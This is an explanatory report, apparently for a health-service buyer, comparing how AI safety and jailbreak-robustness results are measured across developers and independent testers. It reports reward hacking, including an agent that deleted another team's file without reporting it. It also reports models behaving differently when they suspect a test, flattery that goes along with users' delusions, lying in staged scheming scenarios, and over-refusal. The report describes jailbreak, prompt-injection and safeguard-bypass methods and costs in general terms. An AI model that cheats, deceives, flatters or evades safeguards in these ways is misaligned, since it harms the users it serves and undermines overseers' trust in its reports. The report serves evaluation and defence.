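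The AI Index also includes independent results from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the testers added jailbreaks. A model can handle plain requests well and still fail under attack, so these results don't prove any developer's own figure false, but a buyer can't infer resistance to jailbreaks from safety in ordinary use. VentureBeat gives a sharper example from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. Promptfoo's jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI's card had no equivalent figure, so Promptfoo's result adds to the card rather than contradicting it.

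Disclosure has improved much since those early cards. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate results for fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. When VentureBeat compared three developers, only one had published results for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200, and with safeguards on and off. By October, OpenAI was also reporting multi-turn jailbreak results at several attack budgets. Developers now publish far more numbers than in 2024, but these numbers often come from each company's own tests, so the problem Kaiyom and colleagues described persists in a different form.

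A gap in a company's published figures is not necessarily evasion. The contents list of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has no separate heading for multi-turn jailbreaks, although the cards for Astra and for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) do. The results could be in the general jailbreaks section. If they aren't, the service can ask OpenAI for them, and a refusal would be stronger evidence of evasion than the missing heading.

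### Misleading comparisons without dishonesty

These problems can arise without anyone lying. A developer's engineers want a test that finds faults, so they make it harder when models pass, aim it at known weak points and run it on versions without filters. A buyer wants a test that stays the same over time and across companies. One test can rarely meet both needs, and developers mostly write theirs for their engineers.

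Some of the choices made the company look worse. OpenAI lowered its scores by removing easy requests from StrongREJECT, and Anthropic published the unflattering result on Opus 5.5's refusals. If buyers mark a company down for such disclosures, they will reward bidders that tested less or disclosed less.

A company with several accurate figures still has a commercial incentive to announce the best one, and readers cannot tell from the figure alone whether the company chose the test for engineering reasons or to make its product look good. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests checking whether a card lets the reader trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards that address the problem, and finally to the remaining risk.

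According to Opus 5.5's summary, Anthropic found that the model's cyber abilities were equal to or better than those of its earlier models. It responded with a wider margin against jailbreaks and admitted that this causes more false alarms. But the summary doesn't give the margin's size, so the health service would have to ask Anthropic how much risk it thinks is left.

### What only the developer can measure

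Developers can run tests that outsiders usually can't. Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan a covert influence campaign by using a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. An outsider testing the public product might have seen only refusals and learnt nothing about the model's ability to plan such a campaign. That ability matters because it determines how much harm a successful jailbreak could do.

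Developers also have the advantage of access to real use. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests from its live services. These may resemble what patients type more closely than requests invented by an outsider.

Anthropic can also look inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. In its audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These audits weren't jailbreak tests, but they raise a doubt about any test score, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reported how common the awareness was without estimating how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Only someone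 with Anthropic's access could easily make that estimate.

A developer's own figures are most useful for tracking that company over time. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the share of requests the model failed to refuse fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals. Its separate filters could have stopped many of the requests that Sol accepted, so the 41% isn't the share of attacks that would have gotten an answer through to a user.

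A company's figures can reliably show whether its new model is more robust than its old one if it tests both models in the same way, with the same safeguards and the same judge, has checked the judge on both, and trained neither model on the test's jailbreaks. Even then, the trend doesn't show how the company ranks against others, because a company that has improved fivefold may still be behind one that hasn't improved at all.

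The October results for GPT-6 show how a trend can mislead. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. That is a fairly strong result, since it doesn't depend on choosing a favourable number of attempts. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injection attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, so 2.87% and 4.20% succeeded. In OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6, 3.77% succeeded against Sol and 2.94% against Luna.

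Taken at face value, the figures show that Sol improved by about a quarter and Luna got worse by more than 40%. Such a decline would matter to a health service considering Luna, the cheaper model. But OpenAI may have strengthened GPT-Red or changed the test environments between August and October. If so, Luna might not have declined, and Sol might have improved by more than the figures suggest. The service should ask OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna on the October test, which OpenAI can do because it has access to both models and the test.

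## Testing every company's models with one protocol

An outside tester can run several companies' models through the same test, as OpenAI can with its own two models. This takes a shared protocol, meaning one fixed set of requests, attacks, attempts, settings and judging rules for every model. The field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI.

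Three organisations have launched protocols of their own since July 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, estimates in its AI Security Leaderboard how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports the share of attacks that succeed and results on other kinds of bad behaviour. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

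### Choices in designing a protocol

A tester has to choose between fixed attacks, which are the same for every model, and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. Fixed attacks are inexpensive enough to run by the thousand, but they understate what a determined person can do. Timm and colleagues, who built FAR.AI's leaderboard, left out adaptive methods because of their cost. They note that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. A fixed test is therefore better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

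Gray Swan gets adaptive attacks by holding public competitions with cash prizes. In a contest on indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model. Because participants don't spend equal effort on every model, Gray Swan hides the models' names.

The test items can be public or private, with the same trade-off as in companies' own tests. Even public tests with the same name can use different procedures. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original HarmBench applied 16 attack methods to its harmful requests, whereas Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same requests directly and uses a different judge. A supplier could therefore quote an excellent "HarmBench score" from a test that included no jailbreaks.

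Testers also have to decide what to hold equal. Allowing the same number of attempts on every model is simple, but real attackers have budgets, so FAR.AI converts its results into a dollar cost that includes the price of each query. If two models break equally often but one costs five times as much to use, the more expensive one will appear five times as hard to break.

A tester can examine the bare model or the whole product. FAR.AI tested each model through its developer's API, the connection that other software uses, so the results reflect any filters the developer runs there. They don't reflect instructions or filters that a customer such as the health service would add.

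Protocols also differ in whether they count over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. FAR.AI sent only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first. The usual remedy, described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, is to pair prompts that only sound dangerous with prompts that are. The lab marks XSTest as saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for it to separate them.

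| | AI Security Leaderboard | Frontier Hazard Tracker, misuse tests | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations | Single messages and conversations | Common techniques, in one of five tests |
| Test items | Some details withheld from the public | Private | Four public tests and one of its own |
| Result | Dollars to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of a break in one attempt | Weighted mean of refusals and helpful answers |
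| Harmless requests | None | Not in the score | In the score |
| Open-weight models | None | Included | Included, without filters |

MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate benchmark, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in ordinary use and its safety under attack. A model that behaves badly in both conditions also has a small gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model is robust.

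### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of which they adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The 1,000 random jailbreaks already mentioned were such combinations, as were the 500 that an expert chose without tuning them to any particular model.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state an obviously harmful aim. The other half ask for technical details that would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking. Two outside experts rated each request in this second half. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where a request without a stated purpose can more easily have a legitimate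 use.

Sending every combination with every request to four models would have taken more than two million queries, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a field and kept it only if it worked on at least half. They then tried it on 24 new requests with the same pass mark. Finally, they tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and field.

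The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini. Neither set produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results aren't limited to a single release. xAI's newer model wasn't clearly better than its older one. Grok 4.5 had no universal biological jailbreaks, compared with ten for Grok 4.3 in the expert's set, but it had about as many or more in every other field.

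Finding a universal jailbreak by searching at random cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, adds that Grok's figure was $24 for cyberattacks alone. Each average is the amount FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost of a search that tests each combination briefly, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. This calculation discounts jailbreaks that are variations on the same idea.

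By the second method, Grok costs between $102 and $206 to break in four of the five fields, and Gemini costs between $307 and $581. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest field in the launch post but are the most expensive of those four by this method. If the attacker skips the brief test, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so a buyer can rely on the order of the models much more than on the $58 figure.

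For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could give only a lower limit on the cost of finding a working jailbreak, about $14,200. Using the rule of three, they calculated this cost as if the pool contained about three working jailbreaks. The limit would have been higher if they had tried a larger pool without success, so it partly reflects how much FAR.AI tested. Both models have the same limit, so it doesn't show which is more robust. An attacker who adapts to refusals might also find a working jailbreak for less.

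### Filters and missed jailbreaks

Before trying any jailbreak, Timm and colleagues sent each request unchanged ten times. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. The researchers also recorded how often each developer's systems rejected a request before the model could answer. Anthropic's systems rejected every request, while Google's rejected at least 97% of the biological requests but under 3% of the others.

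Biology was the only field where all four companies rejected most requests this early, and the only one where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This suggests the early filters helped. Other defences can work too, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical jailbreak even though OpenAI's systems rejected almost none of the chemical requests early.

However, the biological result is weaker than it looks because FAR.AI's automated judge missed many successful jailbreaks. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe responses but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it also missed 33% in the main biology test, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would be recorded as working on about 48, fewer than the 54 needed to count as universal. The judge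 did record ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so it can't have missed them all.

In the end, human labellers found no real jailbreaks among 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. That is reassuring about the models, but it means nobody knows how many jailbreaks the judge misses on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Even so, the judge would have to miss a great many to close the gap between zero jailbreaks and 385.

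### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. To meet version 1.0, a developer must prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with the five kinds of attack. The necessary defences, which several developers already use in their products, include filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's rules.

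Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies have shown they can stop. Passing doesn't rule out vulnerability to adaptive attacks or to harms outside the five fields. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a requirement in public procurement. The health service could easily adopt it as an entry condition, but would still need its own tests for dangerous medical advice, which the standard doesn't cover.

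### Gray Swan's rates over many attempts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, one for each model release it has measured. Two of the benchmarks test whether jailbreaks can get models to help with chemical and biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. The attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions, which have paid out more than $1 million since September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company offered another $300,000 in October for attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

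Gray Swan gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. The table converts the chemical rates to the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, assuming attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts if independent | Biological, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% |

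A single attempt on Neon is about four times as likely to succeed as one on Astra. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be less than twice as high on Neon as on Astra, and with enough attempts both chances would approach 100%. The headline "Astra is four times safer" would therefore need the words "per attempt".

A 1.4% success rate per attempt gives a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. If Astra always complied with the same few requests and always refused the rest, its rate would still be 1.4% after 50 attempts at each. Attackers who learn from refusals might do better than 51%. A developer may also suspend the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

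Attackers' skill also matters. In Gray Swan's published competition results for 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. Fifty attempts by one of those 1,179 could be a much stronger test than fifty by someone else.

Gray Swan doesn't use the same number of attempts throughout. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a 94.3% success rate for prompt injection against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with 15 attempts. That figure can't be compared with Neon's 5.7%, which covers one attempt at a different kind of attack.

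### Cheating without an attacker

The tracker also measures reward hacking, which means completing a task by cheating its scoring or its rules instead of doing what was asked. This is separate from robustness because nobody is attacking the model. It could matter to the health service if the assistant handles bookings, because an agent told to shorten the waiting list might close open referrals. The case for testing it is that cheating on small tasks is a warning about larger ones, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

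Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. The Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, at 62.8%. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But Claude Opus 5, at 14.1%, cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

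With only 25 scenarios, small gaps mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Neon's 8.0% may be mostly luck. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be mostly luck.

### Counting harmless requests

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains how the Safety Index combines its five tests. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, with more weight on the first. Four of the tests are public. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreak techniques.

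The weight given to each measure can decide which model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, Model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model Y refuses 93% and answers 95%.

- If refusals count twice as much as answers, X scores 89.3 and Y scores 93.7.
- If refusals count nine times as much, X scores 96.1 and Y scores 93.2.

A model that refused everything would score 67 with the first weight and 90 with the second. The health service should therefore look at the two rates separately and choose its own weight. It might well prefer Y, because a patient who can't get an answer about a missed dose may also be harmed.

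The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, including self-harm, child abuse, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out subjects where the right answer depends on judgement or context. That makes the scores easier to defend, but many medical questions depend on context. For example, a nurse on a ward and a patient who has just described feeling hopeless need different answers to a question about the lethal dose of a sedative.

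### Where the results agree and differ

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both rank OpenAI ahead of Google on chemical misuse. The four companies' order on reward hacking looks similar to FAR.AI's ranking. "Look up" marks a rate the buyer would have to find in Gray Swan's report on the model.

| Company | Cost of a universal jailbreak (July) | Chemical break rate, one attempt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
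| OpenAI | Over $14,200 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Over $14,200 (Claude Fable 5) | Look up | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | $278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | $58 (Grok 4.5) | Look up | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The agreement on chemical misuse is good evidence because the two organisations used different attacks and tested different generations of models. The reward hacking results add less evidence, since a company could be good at preventing cheating but bad at stopping jailbreaks.

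The results differ on biology. FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan's rate for Gemini 4 Neon is about twice its rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both results can be right, because a model may sometimes comply even if no single jailbreak works on 75% of requests.

The ranking changes again for indirect prompt injection, where Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. FAR.AI didn't test this. If the health service's assistant will read referral letters and emails from strangers, Google's strength against these attacks may matter more than its weakness against people seeking chemical weapons.

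The Safety Index can't break a tie between the other two programmes, because a company could rank lower on it for refusing too many harmless requests even if its safeguards were the hardest to break. Artificial Analysis updates its leaderboard as new models come out, so the service should take the bidders' refusal and answer rates from the leaderboard on the day it compares them. Of the three programmes' misuse tests, the ones that produce these rates are closest to the service's own concerns, since they cover self-harm.

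### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

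Nobody disputed that the bypass worked, only how much it mattered. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for the Amazon researchers. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company wanted its product back on sale, but outsiders could repeat such a comparison if they had the Amazon report.

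The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, an outside account, also traces the restrictions to the bypass. The government acted within three days, when it couldn't easily have known how little the bypass added. Disputes like this are common, according to Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. He writes that developers listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to fix them.

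Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. It had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would reach only those. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, but it is over-refusal for a programmer with a legitimate question.

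FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after this repair, and found no universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict the Amazon report, because FAR.AI used its own collection of attacks and counted only those that worked on most requests in a field. A narrow bypass would not have counted even if the researchers had found it. The result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried on that week's version of the product. If a bidder cites it, the health service should ask what else people have reported since, and what the company changed in response.

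### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks. The draft Anthropic published has four parts and applies only to cyberattacks.

| Part | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
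| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the final level if the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

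Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain.

By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would probably also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do every part of it. Buyers should know that Anthropic helped write a scale that gives almost no weight to the company's own most public failure. But the rule is reasonable, because blocking one model does little to stop attackers who can get the same help elsewhere.

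The scale measures danger rather than robustness. A weak model that anyone can jailbreak may never get above CJS-0, because its answers give an attacker nothing new, while a very capable model with excellent safeguards could have a single jailbreak rated CJS-4. The scale is also a poor fit for the health service. If the assistant told a suicidal patient how many tablets would be fatal, the capability gain would be zero, since the information is easy to find. The service would need its own scale, based on harm to the patient.

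Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of use, much like the earlier draft, and is based on the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. A shared scale would make claims such as "no critical-severity jailbreak" easier to compare, provided someone other than the developer can check the scores.

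### What one protocol still treats unequally

Open-weight models are the hardest to treat fairly, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself with no filters, on the grounds that a motivated attacker would do the same. This gives a fair picture of the risk to the public, but it may be unfair to a supplier that hosts an open-weight model behind its own good filters. In that case, the health service should test the supplier's finished product.

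The same test can also make an open-weight model look safer than it is, because an attacker can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. FAR.AI's own work shows how useful such a model is. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write harmful requests, then had three other open-weight models rate the drafts because closed models frequently refused.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests of agents. The four open-weight models in the reward hacking test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, although two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored worse than all four. Missing filters probably don't explain this result, because the agents had ordinary tasks and nobody was trying to misuse them. It may reflect the models' training or capability.

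Restricted products cause the opposite problem. A protocol that counts harmful answers would mark Anthropic's Mythos 5 down for having fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and give it no credit for restricting who can use it. Testers may also be unable to access such a product. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and everyone else had to wait. A fair table would list restricted products separately and state who can use them.

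Some models will also have had more training against attacks than others. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which should stop developers from training on the exact requests. But in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers a continuous supply of attack findings for use in filters and safety training. A developer that bought this service could give its models the same kind of advantage in the tracker that OpenAI's models have against GPT-Red.

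FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before it published the leaderboard, so that they could fix what it had found. Google and xAI have strong reason to use it, and their next models should do better on those 67 techniques. To find out whether the models have also become harder to break in other ways, FAR.AI would need to add techniques that no developer has seen and report those results separately.

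## When companies test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both posted their results on 27 August, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that day.

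Each company used its own requests, settings and judges, so the tests didn't follow a shared protocol. Both companies have long since replaced all six models, so the scores don't describe their current ones. The method is still instructive because the same problems arise whenever one bidder quotes its own tests of another bidder's model.

### How the two companies ran the tests

Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models, which would otherwise have blocked many of the test requests. The results therefore describe GPT models and not ChatGPT, as heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out, and a finished product might have done better. OpenAI (2025) reports that it used its existing tests with few changes and usually left Claude's reasoning on. It says it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knew its own models better and had different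 access to them.

Anthropic used three methods, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of the company's report. Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Researchers hand-built fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to do harm. An investigator agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of about 100 turns on each model.

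| Test | Run by | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between instructions | OpenAI | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, slightly ahead of o3 | OpenAI's other models |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, with both Claude models close behind | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Factual questions, fewest wrong answers | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | o3, o4-mini |
| Factual questions, most right answers | OpenAI | OpenAI's models | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
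| Scheming in staged scenarios | OpenAI | o3, Sonnet 4 | o4-mini, Opus 4 with reasoning on |
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | o3, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Flattery | Anthropic | o3 | Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | o3 |

### Conflicts between instructions

In OpenAI's simplest test of this kind, the standing instructions contained a password and the user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. A harder test used whole conversations in which the user tried to get the model to depart from its instructions. Human testers had written the user's messages while looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to the others. OpenAI says it expected Claude to do well because the attacks weren't designed for Claude.

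This test also marked some good behaviour as failure. In one conversation, the instructions required the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend having what sounded like a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain first-aid advice. OpenAI calls this the right decision, but the test counted it as a broken rule. A health service that bought a model based on the raw score would be favouring models that follow such instructions even in an emergency.

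In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, while users offered plausible reasons for an exception. o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off all did very well, and Opus 4 with reasoning on did much worse than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy better than o3 did, but o3 was better at resisting claims that the rules had changed during the conversation. A test that used only one of these arguments could have ranked either of the two first, depending on the argument.

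OpenAI's models have a separate slot for the business customer's instructions. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the slot empty to keep the comparison fair. When OpenAI filled it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. A business using GPT-4.1 would normally fill the slot, so the settings fairest to Anthropic understated the performance OpenAI's customers would get.

### Jailbreaks and a grader that misread Claude

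For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions from StrongREJECT in areas that its own policies prohibit and tried about 20 variations of each. An automated grader rated how harmful each response was. The headline score covered only the worst tenth of the attempts.

That choice makes a grader's false alarms lower the score much more. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly rates 5% of its responses as fully harmful. Those responses make up half of the worst tenth, so the model scores about 0.5 instead of 1.

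OpenAI's grader made more of these mistakes on Claude. In one test, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away tenants he despised. Sonnet 4 refused and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, but the grader failed it because it never said it was refusing. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini came from the grader. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker even after allowing for such errors.

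The scores could overstate Claude's robustness too. Both Claude models resisted some requests in languages with few speakers, apparently because they didn't understand the requests. A later model with better language skills could lose that protection without any change to its safety training.

### Wrong answers or no answer

OpenAI also asked short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA, with web browsing turned off. The Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions on OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer the SimpleQA questions. Even so, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

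OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that o3 got 49% of SimpleQA questions right and 51% wrong. A hypothetical cautious model that declined to answer 70 of every 100 questions and got half of the other 30 right would score 15% right and 15% wrong.

| Measure, per 100 questions | o3 | Cautious model | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49 | 15 | o3 |
| Wrong answers | 51 | 15 | Cautious model |
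| Share right among questions attempted | 49% | 50% | Neither |
| One point per right answer, minus half a point per wrong one | 23.5 | 7.5 | o3 |
| One point per right answer, minus two points per wrong one | −53 | −15 | Cautious model |

One company could truthfully advertise three times as many right answers, and its rival less than a third as many wrong ones. Under the points system, the ranking flips once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.94 of the points for a right one. The health service would probably set the penalty well above that, since a patient given the wrong dose is usually worse off than one told to ask a pharmacist. It would also need to require the assistant to answer a minimum share of questions, so that a model can't win by declining them all.

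This test would be a poor guide to how well an assistant performs when it can search approved medical sources. OpenAI found that the questions became almost trivial for current models when browsing was on.

In Anthropic's tests, it was OpenAI's o3 that looked overcautious, refusing inappropriately in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Each company therefore found that its rival's best models refused too much. Both findings can be true, because Claude declined questions it was unsure about and o3 declined requests it took to be harmful, a difference that a single "refusal rate" would have hidden.

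### Misuse and flattery in long conversations

Anthropic's tests found a weakness in o4-mini that OpenAI's jailbreak test had missed. In OpenAI's test, o4-mini resisted altered requests almost as well as o3. In Anthropic's simulations, however, it was among the three models that helped most readily with drug synthesis, biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, especially when its standing instructions were permissive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* groups o4-mini with the models that resist jailbreaks, so a buyer who relied on that description would have missed Anthropic's result.

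Accounts differ on how much persuasion the weaker models needed. The *Findings* summary describes cases where little more than a direct request was enough, while heise describes a lot of repetition and flimsy excuses. Knowing how many attempts each success took would settle this.

All the models flattered users to some degree. The most worrying cases involved simulated users with delusions, some of them paranoid. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4 were the most likely to disagree at first and later go along with the delusion. A test that stopped after one reply would have recorded only the disagreement. For a health service, this may be the most relevant result of the exercise.

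### Staged scenarios

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, built 13 scenarios to test for scheming. Each put an agent under pressure to act wrongly and then lie about it. In one, the agent had an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the rates of scheming.

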